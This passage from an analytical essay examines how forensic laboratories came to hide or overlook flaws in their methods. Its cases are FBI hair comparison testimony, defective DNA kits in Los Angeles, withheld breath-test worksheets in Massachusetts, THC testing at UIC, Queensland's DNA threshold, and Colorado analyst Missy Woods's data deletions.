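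Vaughan's own case complicates this view, because on the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued against launching in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. A practice can become normal for most of a group while some members still see the danger, and their warnings then have to reach someone who will act on them.

### Warnings without an owner

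Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing things, even if nobody intends to keep a secret. Specialists know their own part of the work and little about the rest. Each level of management passes a shorter summary to the level above and often leaves out the doubts. A warning may go unread in an accessible file because nobody has a reason to open it.

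Flaws in evaluations are especially likely to stay hidden without anyone deciding to hide them, because the people who use the results usually work somewhere else. In the invented drunk-driving case, the laboratory may never have learned whether the driver pleaded guilty, let alone that another court later used the conviction, so even a chemist who wanted to warn everyone affected would not know whom to call.

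Often it is also nobody's job to act on a warning. The chemist assumes the quality manager will tell the courts. The quality manager thinks that is the lawyers' job, and the lawyers are waiting for the chemist to say whether the warning matters.

### How hair comparison worked

FBI examiners overstated the evidence from microscopic hair comparison for decades, which makes it a good test of whether sincere belief can keep a flaw hidden. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. An examiner uses a microscope to compare a hair of unknown origin, usually from a crime scene, with a sample of around 50 hairs from a known person. The examiner compares more than 20 characteristics and decides whether the unknown hair is "consistent" with the sample.

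Hairs from one head vary, so examiners did not always require a single known hair to match the unknown one in every characteristic. They could compare the unknown hair with the range found across the whole sample. This makes a finding of consistency easier to reach, but leaves open how many other people's samples would also have passed.

Hairs from different people can look alike under a microscope, and no one knew how often they do. By the mid-1980s, the accepted wording was that a person "could be" the source, as one member of a pool of possible donors of unknown size. As Cole and colleagues point out, that pool could be ten people or ten million. The Canadian researcher Barry Gaudette had tried to estimate the chances of a coincidental match in the 1970s, but critics found fault with his methods. Two former chiefs of the FBI's hair unit later said they had not been properly trained to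 tell jurors how often different people's hairs might appear to match.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that missing figure. Suppose that N people other than the defendant could have left the hair, and that before anyone looks at it, each is as likely a source as the defendant. Let f be the chance that an examiner would call the hair consistent with a person who did not leave it. If the examiner would always recognize the true source as consistent, the probability that the defendant left the hair is

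1 / (1 + fN)

With 100,000 other possible sources, the probability is about one in 10,000 if f is one in ten, about 9 percent if f is one in 10,000, and about 91 percent if f is one in a million. The examiner would say "consistent" in all three cases. Other evidence against the defendant would change the starting point, but a juror would still need f to know how much the hair evidence adds.

### What the reviewers counted

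In 2012 the FBI agreed to review its examiners' old hair-comparison testimony together with the US Justice Department and two defense groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). They settled on three types of erroneous statement. In Error Type 1, the examiner said or implied that a hair came from one particular person and no one else. In Error Type 2, the examiner gave a probability for the finding, or called it rare or likely in a way that suggested valid statistics. In Error Type 3, the examiner supported the conclusion by citing how many hairs they had worked on and how seldom hairs from two people had looked the same.

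The appeal to experience has the same defect as an invented statistic, although it sounds the most reasonable. An examiner who has handled thousands of hairs hasn't compared each one with all the others, and the people whose hair reaches a crime laboratory are not a random sample of the population. In 1985, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest criticized experts' testimony that they had never found two people's hairs alike, calling it very misleading and unsupported by any data.

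The joint announcement of the first results, which NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reproduces, covered 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped incriminate the defendant. An update followed in 2018, and Cole and colleagues compiled both sets of figures:

| Material reviewed | Number | With erroneous statements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial testimony, 2015 | 268 | 257 | 96% |
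| Trial transcripts, 2018 | 484 | 450 | 93% |
| Written laboratory reports, 2018 | 1,729 | 856 | 50% |

The reviewers checked what examiners had said about the hairs but did not re-examine the hairs, so these percentages do not measure how often examiners matched a hair to the wrong person. An examiner could correctly link a hair to a guilty man and still testify erroneously by claiming that it could have come from nobody else. Another could properly say that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's when it belonged to a stranger. According to Cole and colleagues, a 96 percent rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of wrong matches from zero to 100 percent.

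Proper wording did not protect defendants either. Cole and colleagues applied the same definitions to exonerations and found erroneous statements in only 39 percent of the cases in which state or local examiners had testified. In the other 61 percent, defendants were wrongfully convicted after testimony that the FBI would have called appropriate. The 39 percent may be too low, because the study lacked complete transcripts for about 70 percent of its cases. Even so, the flaw in the method extended beyond the three error types. Jurors heard that a hair was consistent but had no way to judge how much that meant, and a review limited to overstatement would miss those cases.

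### Did the examiners believe what they said?

According to NACDL, 26 of the FBI's 28 hair examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. When nearly everybody in a unit makes the same kind of mistake, a shared habit is a more likely cause than 26 separate decisions to mislead. The FBI also spread the habit through its two-week courses, which included some of the same flawed language and reached several hundred state and local examiners over 25 years. One of them was Joyce Gilchrist, whose course notes suggest that the instructors taught her to get around the method's limits by citing how rarely she had seen similar hairs from different people.

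The written reports are harder to reconcile with sincere belief, because erroneous statements were 86 percent more common in testimony than in reports. If examiners could describe a hair cautiously on paper, they might have known what they were entitled to say. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that examiners wanted to win the trial, perhaps because prosecutors pressed them or cross-examination provoked them.

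They also give less damning explanations. Testimony is longer than a report, so it has more room for mistakes. Reports followed templates, whereas examiners had no explicit criteria for what they could say in court, so some of the reports' caution may have come from the template. The reports and transcripts may also have come from different kinds of cases. Reports without a transcript probably came mostly from guilty pleas, while the other evidence tends to be less clear in cases that go to trial. Half the reports also contained erroneous statements, which is a high rate if the examiners knew better and were choosing their words carefully.

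The FBI commissioned a consultancy, ABS Group, to find out how this had happened. In its 2018 root-cause analysis, ABS Group mainly blamed the laboratory's culture, in which leadership was insufficient and management was overconfident. This supports the sincere-belief explanation, but the FBI was the client, and overconfidence is a less embarrassing finding than dishonesty.

Management had received warnings. In June 1985 the FBI hosted an international symposium on hair comparison, where experts discussed at length what an examiner could properly report. Its more senior representatives accepted by then that hair could not identify a single individual, though they still thought it could offer strong support. A subcommittee proposed wording for reports and testimony, but the FBI did not formally adopt it or any other guidance afterwards. ABS Group found that examiners made too little use of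 the symposium's proceedings, which were available to them.

In 1991, after someone complained that an FBI examiner had used the phrase "perfect match," managers advised against it. At O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, another examiner tried to say "match." The judge barred the word, and the unit chief told examiners to stop using it. Both instructions applied only to future testimony, so defendants who had already been convicted would not have learned from them that examiners had overstated the evidence to their juries. Concern about the testimony spread only after Donald Gates was exonerated in 2009.

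This fits Vaughan's pattern fairly well. The FBI treated each complaint as a problem with a word. John Morgan, the consultant who reviewed forensic errors in exoneration cases for the National Institute of Justice, describes a similar drift he calls "probative value creep." As Cole and colleagues report, he argues that many analysts kept to "similar physical characteristics" just after the symposium, but over time almost all of them moved to "consistent with," the strongest wording proposed there.

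But the 1985 symposium suggests that sincere belief doesn't explain all three error types equally well. It is plausible for statistics and appeals to experience, since even the subcommittee proposed some wording that the FBI now regards as going beyond the science. It is a weaker excuse for claims that a hair came from one person and no other, because senior people had already given up that position. The FBI has never published how often each error type occurred, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 450 transcripts contained a claim that the laboratory's own leaders no longer accepted.

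### The DNA kits in Los Angeles

Belief played a smaller part in a more recent failure in Los Angeles. According to a statement by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2025), the manufacturer of its DNA testing kits wrote in a letter dated August 28, 2024 that one lot was prone to "intermittently poor performance" and could give incomplete results. The manufacturer recommended that the department stop using those kits and offered free replacements. The department's laboratory used the lot from July 2024 through February 2025. A supervisor became aware of the letter on March 24, 2025, nearly seven months after its date, and the department announced the problem two days later.

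Accounts differ on what happened to the letter. CBS News' *Faulty DNA test kits forces LA County Sheriff to review cases* reported that someone had forwarded it to a person who no longer worked at the department. Blakinger's *LASD to retest 4,000 DNA samples after using faulty test kits*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that it reached a civilian employee who neither threw the kits out nor sent them back, and that officials would not say when or why that person had left. The department's statement fits both versions. It mentions an individual "who is no longer employed by the Department," which means the person had left by March 2025, but it doesn't specify whether they had left before the letter arrived.

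If the letter went to an abandoned mailbox, nobody in the laboratory knew of the flaw, and the information was simply lost. If an employee read it and did nothing, the laboratory buried the flaw in the broad sense that includes forgetting. In both cases the warning depended on one person, and nobody else noticed that it had gone unanswered.

Concealment would have made little financial sense. The replacement kits were free, and in late August the laboratory had been using the original kits for two months at most. The department now expects to retest about 4,000 samples. If the laboratory used the kits at a steady rate, the department would have had only about 1,000 to retest had it acted on the letter at once. After a supervisor found the letter, the department came forward before anyone exposed the problem. The statement does not explain why the laboratory had stopped using the lot in February,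 weeks before the supervisor found the letter, but the lot may have run out.

The manufacturer thought the kits were unlikely to have falsely identified anyone. But an incomplete DNA profile could fail to clear a suspect, and some samples are too small to test again. The laboratory also had to work out whom to tell. Its director, Jim Carroll, told NBC Los Angeles that one case might involve a single sample or dozens, and that staff were still "mining all of the data" to identify the cases (*LA County retesting 4,000 DNA samples due to defective test kits*, 2025). So the laboratory knew roughly how many samples were in doubt before it knew which prosecutions had used them. The county's public defender, Ricardo García, said the problem affected countless pending and decided cases.

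### When ignorance is useful

A skeptic can reply that organizations often find it convenient not to know. A manager who suspects a flaw can decline to pay for a study, discourage staff from writing things down, or leave nobody in charge of incoming warnings. If the flaw is later discovered, everyone can honestly say they didn't know about it. The Post Office's refusal in 2010 to commission a review had this effect, whatever its purpose. The duty to disclose under *Brady* doesn't prevent this ignorance, because a laboratory that never tests its method has no results to disclose.

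Hair comparison gives some support to skeptics of this view. Prosecutors liked hair matches, and a sound study of how often different people's hairs look alike might have shown that the matches had very little value as evidence. Without such a study, examiners could keep calling matches rare.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Merely benefiting from ignorance doesn't meet this standard. Almost every undiscovered flaw benefits the organization that has it, at least for a while, so treating benefit as proof of intent would count almost every innocent mistake as deliberate.

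The FBI's behavior does not look much like deliberate avoidance. It invited experts from around the world to discuss the limits of hair comparison and taught the technique to hundreds of outsiders. An organization that privately doubted its method would have had good reason to avoid both. In Los Angeles, the department gained nothing from its ignorance and quadrupled its own work.

This answer works better for individuals than for organizations. Every examiner in a laboratory can be sincere while the laboratory, without anyone planning it, spends its money on casework and never tests the method. Managers approve projects that promise good news more readily than ones that might reopen old cases, so over the years the organization learns much more about some things than others. Incentives like those in the cost model can therefore shape what people come to believe. Overconfident management,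 the cause that ABS Group identified, could have developed this way.

### Records that would separate ignorance from concealment

In Los Angeles, the log of who received and opened the manufacturer's letter, and the date that person left, would mostly settle whether anyone chose to hide the flaw. If the employee was still there, how they used the kits afterwards would also be evidence. Quietly keeping the good kits for important cases would show that the employee understood the warning, since someone who had forgotten the letter would have gone on using the defective lot for everything.

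People who believe in a method use it when their own interests are at stake, and describe it in private much as they do in public. A manager who vouches for a test in court but asks for a second method in an internal matter probably doesn't believe in the test. The Post Office's lawyers drafted one explanation for replacing their expert and discussed a different one among themselves, which is better evidence of concealment than years of silence would be.

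Rejected proposals are also informative if someone recorded the reasons. If staff proposed a validation study and managers refused because they considered the method proven, this suggests overconfidence. If managers refused because the results might have to go to defense lawyers, they were deliberately staying ignorant. Ismay's report contains both kinds of reason, so it is hard to classify. A laboratory that investigates the causes of its errors as they occur leaves better records, and the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) in Forensic Science* urged the US Attorney General to direct federal and federally funded laboratories to adopt protocols for doing so. Missing records are weaker evidence, because somebody may have destroyed them or nobody may have thought the matter worth recording. The exception is when there was an instruction not to keep them, as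 Clarke heard there was at the Post Office.

For the hair examiners, the most useful evidence would be the written report and the trial testimony from the same case. If an examiner wrote "could be" and then told the jury that the hair came from the defendant, differences between cases that ended in guilty pleas and cases that went to trial could not explain the change. Notes of the examiner's meetings with the prosecutor might show who wanted the stronger wording. The FBI's reviewers read both documents in some cases, but when Cole and colleagues wrote in December 2023, the FBI had not released the transcripts or the names of the cases.

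## What laboratories knew while they kept reporting results

The view that organizations bury flaws to avoid the consequences of reporting them only works if someone who could have reported a flaw understood it. On the competing view, either nobody understood it or the people who did couldn't get the news to the courts. A laboratory's files should look different in the two cases. If managers hid a flaw, older documents will show that they recognized it while telling outsiders something else. If they didn't recognize it, the files will contain scattered signs that nobody put together.

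Lawsuits, inquiries and records requests have revealed enough from the files of laboratories in Massachusetts, Illinois, Queensland and Colorado to compare them with these predictions. In the first three, the flaw was in how the laboratory worked, while in Colorado a single analyst altered data. Colorado's Bureau of Investigation could have blamed her as soon as colleagues complained, but prosecutors and defendants heard nothing for about nine years.

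### Breath tests in Massachusetts

The Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of the state police crime laboratory, certifies every breath-testing machine that Massachusetts police use. In June 2011, when it had a supervisor and three other scientists, it began replacing an older model with the Draeger Alcotest 9510. A scientist had to calibrate and certify each machine once a year, ticking off the steps on a worksheet. If a machine failed, the scientist set it aside, put the half-finished worksheet in its folder and tried again later, according to *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (Gaziano, 2023), a decision of the state's highest court. After a second failure, the office sent the machine to the manufacturer.

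The office had no written protocol for these procedures until September 2014. A trial judge found that staff passed them on by "word of mouth around the lab" and that the resulting certifications were not scientifically reliable, although the machine itself could produce reliable readings.

A second attempt is harmless if the first failed because of a loose hose, but less so if the machine is erratic. As an invented example, suppose a machine that should fail has a 20 percent chance of passing each attempt. With two attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Someone who sees only the successful worksheet cannot tell whether the machine is sound or passed by chance, so the failed worksheets were the best evidence of how often the office had to try twice.

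Defendants rarely saw them. Prosecutors requested records on a form with four checkboxes and no space for anything else, and the office wanted a court order before supplying other documents. It usually mailed the certification records with an affidavit so that its scientists didn't have to testify. Until June 2015, Massachusetts courts admitted breath results without question.

That year the state's highest court allowed defendants to challenge the science, and about 600 of them ended up before one judge. He ordered the office to produce every certification worksheet for the Alcotest 9510 since 2011. The office handed over 1,976, and a laboratory attorney who had not helped review the files told the court that these were all of them. Only eleven of those worksheets recorded a failure. The office had withheld another 432, all of which recorded failures.

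The worksheets the judge received would have given him a failure rate of about 0.6 percent. With the missing worksheets included, the rate was about 18 percent (443 of 2,408). He did not know this in February 2017, when he ruled that results from machines certified before the written protocol were presumptively unreliable and that later results were presumptively reliable.

The ruling led indirectly to the exposure. Prosecutors who wanted to use an older result now had to prove that the machine that produced it had been sound, so they began calling the office's scientists as witnesses. On August 2, 2017, after one of them had testified, a judge found that the office had not disclosed failed worksheets for that machine. At about the same time, defense lawyers received far more worksheets through a public records request than the court had been given. The state's public safety secretary ordered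 an investigation at the end of August.

The investigators found that the supervisor, Melissa O'Meara, had insisted that her staff remove failed worksheets from the packages they sent out. She told them she regarded a failed attempt as "data not reported." She reasoned that the failures proved nothing because every machine that drivers had blown into had eventually passed.

O'Meara may well have believed this, since a chemist who trusts her machines could make that judgment about materiality in good faith. But the court had ordered all the worksheets, and deciding which of them mattered was the judge's job. The office was also in the habit of withholding documents before that order. In March 2013, for example, a court ordered it to turn over all documents on the testing and repair of one machine, and it left out a report that was in that machine's file.

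The Massachusetts case supports the cost view's claim that organizations know about the flaws they bury. The people who ran the evaluation knew about the failures, and the state later agreed in a joint statement of facts that the office had intentionally withheld the worksheets. The evidence on motive is weaker. Gaziano cites no memo in which anyone worried about reopened convictions, and the investigators blamed an insular culture that was "reflexively guarded." People can withhold records out of habit, without considering the consequences of disclosure.

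The competing view explains more outside the Office of Alcohol Testing. Prosecutors told the judge that they had complied because they did not know about the policy on failed worksheets. The crime laboratory had five people answering requests for records about DNA, firearms and other evidence, but the office answered its own requests and did not normally consult the laboratory's lawyers.

Police stopped Lindsay Hallinan at a checkpoint in October 2013, and the machine gave a reading of 0.23 percent, nearly three times the legal limit. Her lawyer thought she could not win, and the next month she made an admission that the courts treat like a guilty plea. She later tried to withdraw it, but the trial judge refused. She had never asked for the machine's records, so she could not connect the misconduct to her own case.

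The high court reversed that decision in April 2023, holding that the misconduct had violated the due process rights of about 27,000 defendants. Anyone who pleaded guilty or lost at trial after an Alcotest 9510 reading taken between June 1, 2011, and April 18, 2019, no longer has to prove that the misconduct affected the case. Defendants who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so with full information. The court declined to dismiss all the cases, because prosecutors can prove drunk driving in other ways, such as through field sobriety tests. The 27,000 are therefore people whose cases included a doubtful test. Nobody knows how many of the readings were wrong, and nobody is likely to find out this long afterward.

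### THC tests in Illinois

A toxicology laboratory at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) tested blood and urine for cannabis, mostly for drunk- and drugged-driving investigations in 17 counties. One of its flaws concerned distinguishing two forms of THC. Delta-9 THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Delta-8 THC, which people could buy legally, has the same atoms but one chemical bond in a different place, so the two weigh the same and an instrument that identifies compounds by weight can confuse them. Chemists first have to separate them by how long each takes to travel through a narrow column. Each then appears as a peak on a chart, and if the peaks overlap, some of the delta-8 can count as delta-9. A driver who had used a legal product could therefore appear to have more of the prohibited delta-9 in the blood than was there.

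According to Injustice Watch, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, the laboratory discovered in 2021 that it could not tell the two forms apart and did nothing to fix its methods. It kept testing human samples until 2024. Between 2016 and 2024 it used discredited methods and faulty machinery in more than 2,200 cases.

The laboratory also reported THC levels in urine. THC itself does not show up in urine, and the breakdown products that do cannot establish whether someone was high while driving. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation here, because the staff put the numbers in reports and defended them in court, where any competent opposing expert could have objected. The FBI's hair examiners had been just as open about using a weak method.

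The laboratory's lead toxicologist was also its quality manager, so a colleague worried about the THC results would normally have taken that concern to the person most responsible for them. An accreditation agency later found that this toxicologist had given "inaccurate and unqualified testimony" in at least one case.

Defense lawyers had complained about the laboratory for years. In January 2025, the chief prosecutor of DuPage County exonerated 18 people and dropped charges against another because he could no longer rely on the laboratory's results. Injustice Watch published its investigation the same year. Nearly two dozen known wrongful convictions are now linked to the laboratory.

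In May 2025, lawyers hired by the university reported that the laboratory's methods had been "at all times appropriate" and that no analyst had knowingly given false testimony. The Illinois Forensic Science Commission, a public body that monitors the state's crime laboratories, spent six months reviewing their report. In 2026 it found that the lawyers lacked scientific support for two of their main conclusions, and that their report suggested a "fundamental lack of understanding" of forensic toxicology. It called for a full audit by independent scientists. The university replied that it was reviewing the commission's assessment, which is only advisory.

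By then, prosecutors had cited the lawyers' report for the university as a reason not to reopen the conviction of William Bishop, whose defense lawyers had asked for a review. Bishop is serving 31 years for murder and aggravated driving under the influence after a fatal crash in 2020, and the laboratory's analysis of his blood was part of the case against him. The report had become another evaluation that a later decision relied on, so the effects of the original error spread further.

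Donald Ramsell, a defense lawyer, told Injustice Watch that the university was trying to discourage lawsuits. He represents drivers and is not neutral, but the sequence of events is consistent with his claim. The university had also reported that it could not compile a list of other cases in which the toxicologist might have testified misleadingly. A public records request then turned up her own log, which listed 41 cases. Either the lawyers did not ask her colleagues for a log or they preferred not to have one.

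The report is better evidence about 2025 than about 2021. Once the flaw was public, the university faced the risk of lawsuits and had good reason to minimize it. But the chemists who noticed the overlap four years earlier may have thought it affected few samples, or hoped to fix it later, and no published document gives their reasons. For the delta-8 problem, the Illinois case supports the cost view's claim that people inside knew, but it does not yet establish why they kept reporting results. Most of the people affected may still not know about the problem, since neither the university nor the prosecutors' offices had notified them when the commission criticized the handling of it.

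### DNA samples in Queensland

Queensland's state laboratory tests DNA for the police. Its scientists extract the DNA from a swab into a small amount of liquid and measure its concentration. If it is very low, they can remove some of the liquid to raise it and then try to get a profile. This takes time and often fails.

In early 2018 the laboratory's managers gave the police an "options paper" proposing that the laboratory stop automatically concentrating weak samples from major crimes, arguing that they seldom yielded anything useful. The police agreed. From then on, the laboratory did not process such samples further if they contained less than 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microliter, unless somebody asked. At that threshold, 30 microliters would hold the DNA of about 40 human cells, which is sometimes enough for scientists to get a profile.

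The laboratory had chosen not to process these samples further, but it reported them as "DNA insufficient for further processing." A detective or a juror would take this to mean that further work was impossible. The wording also discouraged the police from asking the laboratory to continue, which was the only way a sample could still be processed, because an investigator who believed that a rape kit held too little DNA had no reason to ask.

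*Final Report* (Sofronoff, 2022), from a public inquiry led by a former judge, found that the laboratory had had serious problems for many years, some amounting to "grave maladministration involving dishonesty." Several of its scientists had protested for years about what they saw as a lack of scientific integrity. Sofronoff wrote that one of them, Amanda Reeves, was "treated cruelly."

The affair became public because of the murder of Shandee Blackburn, a 23-year-old who was stabbed to death in 2013 as she walked home from work. Some samples from the scene almost certainly came from spilled blood, yet the laboratory obtained no DNA result from them. In late 2021 the journalist Hedley Thomas broadcast a podcast in which Kirsty Wright, a forensic biologist, said that the laboratory appeared to have mishandled the testing.

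The state's premier and health minister then assured the public that all was well. Their department had briefed them with information from the laboratory's managing scientist, Cathie Allen. Sofronoff found that this information was misleading and that Allen had long been lying to her immediate supervisor and to senior police about the laboratory's work. He wrote that the ministers could not have known this. They had to choose between believing a newspaper and believing their own officials, and they took no action.

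Inspector David Neville of the Queensland police had meanwhile been pursuing discrepancies in what the laboratory told him. In May 2022 the police wrote to a government taskforce that they had no confidence in the laboratory. The police were its main customer, so the government could not dismiss them as easily as a podcast, and it soon announced an inquiry. Sofronoff thought the problems would never have come to light without the persistence of Wright, Thomas, Neville, Blackburn's mother and the scientists who came forward.

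Innocent ignorance explains very little of this, because the scientists recognized the dangers and told their managers. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits the ministers, who were at the end of a long chain of briefings, but it does not explain the conduct of a managing scientist who, if Sofronoff was right, misled the people above her.

The cost view also needs some adjustment. The laboratory seems to have adopted the 2018 threshold to save work, when it had nothing to hide. The untested samples accumulated afterwards, and the laboratory would have to go back to them if it admitted that the rule was wrong. This resembles the worked example, in which each year of waiting makes the flaw harder to admit. A manager can adopt a shortcut for efficiency and later defend it for a much worse reason, to avoid going back to the work it skipped.

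After Sofronoff's inquiry, Wright kept raising concerns about an automated DNA extraction method that the laboratory had introduced in 2007. In the laboratory's own trial, the method had recovered far less DNA than extraction by hand. In 2023 the government appointed Annabelle Bennett, a former federal judge, to lead a second inquiry, which examined the method. The laboratory had therefore had the evidence from the beginning, but that does not establish who had understood it.

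The affected cases are hard to count because the two flaws overlap. A sample with plenty of DNA on the swab could have lost much of it during extraction and then fallen below a threshold. The total is in the thousands and depends on which years and which flaws one includes.

### One analyst in Colorado

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked as a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years and handled more than 10,700 cases. Before building a profile, an analyst measures how much DNA a sample contains and how much of it is male. The analyst also runs a reagent blank, a tube that holds the chemicals but no sample. If DNA turns up in the blank, the run may be contaminated, and the analyst has to stop and find the cause.

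In the bureau's internal affairs report, *Report of Investigation*, Hassenstab (2024) described how Woods avoided this work. The instrument exported its readings to a spreadsheet, where she deleted or changed numbers. By November 2023 colleagues had identified 153 cases in which a value was missing from the blank, and eight in which she had deleted data and wrongly reported that a sample contained no male DNA. Although the final result may still be correct when a blank's value has been deleted, a false report of no male DNA could end the search for a rapist.

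A reviewer noticed missing data in 2014 or 2015 and, according to the Colorado Sun, took the concern to a technical leader, but the bureau opened no incident review. In July 2018 another reviewer compared one of Woods's spreadsheets with the data on the instrument and found that values had disappeared. Notes from the time record that Woods saw the result and did not want to redo the work, "so she deleted the values."

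Managers took her off casework and let her return in November. The quality manager did not finish reviewing the incident until June 2021, after a supervisor incorrectly confirmed that nothing similar had happened since. A few comparisons with the instrument, like the one that exposed her in 2018, would probably have revealed the supervisor's mistake.

An intern exposed her by accident in September 2023, while reviewing old cases to find out whether certain swabs from sexual assault kits were worth taking. The spreadsheet for a 2018 case showed how many rounds of copying the instrument had needed to detect male DNA, but not the quantity of DNA. The instrument calculates the quantity from the number of rounds, so it never reports one without the other. Ten days after the intern asked about it, the laboratory had found more than 30 cases with deleted data, and by January 2024 it had found 652.

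On November 6, 2023, the bureau notified district attorneys and issued a press release about "anomalies" it had found "as part of an internal process." The release noted that the laboratory had passed an on-site accreditation assessment that April. It did not mention the earlier warnings, which the public learned about in 2024 when the bureau released Hassenstab's findings.

The bureau lost evidence because of the delay. Staff had been deleting files from the DNA instruments during quarterly maintenance without keeping a full backup, which limited how far investigators could check Woods's work from August 2019 onward. If managers had searched her cases in 2018, they could have ordered staff to keep the files. The bureau currently counts 1,045 affected cases, about one in ten of those she handled, but the true number may be higher. Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced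 to prison in DNA scandal* (2026) pointed out that the bureau's list does not include the case of Michael Clark, who spent more than 12 years in prison for murder. A court vacated his conviction after an independent laboratory retested the DNA and got results inconsistent with some of Woods's.

Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to four felonies: cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, 2026) dates her crimes from 2008 to 2023. In September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison.

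Her supervisors' role is less clear. In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Exoneration Project asked the Colorado Supreme Court to hold the state responsible. The Denver Focal's *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026) quotes the ACLU's Matthew Segal, who said that supervisors learned of fraud in 2014 and 2018 and "covered it up" instead of disclosing it. The ACLU wants to shift the burden of proof from defendants to the state, which would have to show that a given case was not tainted.

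The bureau's spokesman, Rob Low, replied that it had addressed the issues extensively, had confidence in its staff and believed the courts were the best place for questions about individual cases. In the remarks quoted, he did not respond to the charge against the supervisors. *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs* reports that the director, Armando Saldate, had conceded two months earlier that the bureau missed signs for years (Vaccarelli, 2026). "Missed" is too mild a word, because trained reviewers had complained twice and the second complaint led to a suspension.

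Still, the published evidence does not establish a cover-up in Segal's sense. It shows that managers knew in 2018 that Woods had deliberately deleted data, and that neither prosecutors nor defendants heard about it. No published note records a decision to withhold this from them. The managers may have treated the deletion as a lapse by an overworked employee, which would fit the normalization that Vaughan described. Colorado Politics reported that Woods briefly underwent therapy before returning.

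Other evidence points to incentives. Woods was among the laboratory's most productive scientists, and managers would have lost much of her output by removing her. Consultants hired by the bureau found that supervisors rewarded speed and that staff were afraid to challenge favored colleagues. They called the leadership's response to serious irregularities "slow, fragmented and overly narrow," as quoted in The Denver Gazette's *Report outlines 'autocratic, punitive' culture at Colorado Bureau of Investigations*. These incentives could have kept managers from questioning Woods further even if nobody had estimated the cost of reopening 10,000 cases, as long as questioning her was more unpleasant than letting her work.

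A reviewer who wanted to bypass the managers would have had trouble finding anyone to tell. The bureau's federal grant required that an outside body be able to investigate serious misconduct, and the bureau had named the Jefferson County Sheriff's Office. When advocates asked that office for records of its role, it had none. ACLU of Colorado (2024), in a joint letter with the Korey Wise Innocence Project, suggested that the sheriff's office may not have known it had this role.

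The Woods case is closer to a flaw in a method than it first appears, because the laboratory's way of checking results was also flawed. Reviewers normally looked at spreadsheets that the analyst could edit, so they might notice a missing number but not a changed one, whichever analyst had done the work. Once the bureau could attribute everything to one person, it acted quickly, notifying district attorneys seven weeks after the intern's question. In August 2025 Saldate still said he was confident that the scandal was confined to Woods. The bureau's team saw no similar problems in other analysts' data, which is reassuring about those analysts but not about the method of review.

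A Colorado trial judge went further than the bureau when he dismissed a child sexual assault case in August 2026, blaming both Woods and "an agency with little taste for oversight." Prosecutors appealed, saying Woods had altered nothing in that case. The state's supreme court will hear arguments on January 13, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026).

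### Flaws that nobody has exposed

In all four places, someone inside the laboratory knew something important years before the public did. But these cases can be studied only because someone exposed them, and some kinds of flaw may be more likely to be exposed than others. The cases therefore can't establish that most hidden flaws follow this pattern, or that the cost view is mostly right about knowledge.

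The flaws that outsiders learn about may give a misleading picture of how often managers knew. In an invented example, 100 laboratories have serious flaws. Managers know and keep quiet in 20 of them, and nobody has noticed in the other 80. If angry colleagues and incriminating paperwork give the first group a 40 percent chance of exposure, and the second group has a 10 percent chance, outsiders will learn of eight laboratories of each kind. Managers will seem to have known about half of all hidden flaws, when the true share is a fifth. If managers who know are instead good at destroying evidence and have only a 5 percent chance of exposure, outsiders will find one such laboratory and eight where nobody had noticed the flaw, so knowing silence will seem rarer than it is. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

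Whether a flaw is exposed also depends on who pursues it. In Massachusetts, about 600 defendants pooled their challenges and still needed an unplanned disclosure in a courtroom. In Queensland, a murder victim's mother, a well-known journalist and a police inspector all refused to give up. A flaw that mainly affects people who plead guilty to minor offenses, one at a time, would attract far less effort. Laboratories that disclosed a flaw promptly are also underrepresented here, because they seldom face a public inquiry that publishes their emails.

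These four cases prove that laboratories sometimes knowingly stay silent about flaws, and that an accredited laboratory can do so for years. Four laboratories are too few to establish how common this is, since the United States alone has hundreds. To find out, someone would have to choose laboratories at random and compare their instrument data with what they reported.

### How long the flaws stayed hidden

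The same bias affects the delays before flaws come to light. A flaw that dates from 2015 and takes 20 years to surface will not appear in any list before 2035, so a list compiled in 2026 leaves out the slowest recent cases. Typical delays are probably longer than those in the exposed cases.

The delays also have different starting points. The Massachusetts delay runs from when the office began withholding exculpatory records, and the Illinois delay from when the laboratory discovered that it could not separate the two forms of THC. The delay for Queensland's threshold runs from the options paper, because the scientists' individual warnings about the threshold came at various times afterwards. The delay for the extraction method runs from the method's introduction. The Colorado delay runs from the first reviewer's complaint; counting from the 2018 incident instead would shorten it to about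 five years.

| Laboratory and flaw | First sign inside | Known outside | Delay | Who exposed it | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, breath-test certification | June 2011 | August 2017 | About 6 years | Defense lawyers, through testimony and a records request | About 27,000 defendants |
| Illinois, THC testing | 2021 | By January 2025 | 3 to 4 years | Defense lawyers and journalists | More than 2,200 cases |
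| Queensland, DNA threshold | Early 2018 | Late 2021 to 2022 | About 4 years | Staff scientists, an outside biologist, a journalist and a police inspector | Thousands of cases across both Queensland flaws |
| Queensland, DNA extraction | 2007 | 2023 | About 16 years | The same outside biologist | Included above |
| Colorado, altered DNA data | 2014 | November 2023 | About 9 years | An intern | At least 1,045 cases |

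## How far a review should reach and who should run it

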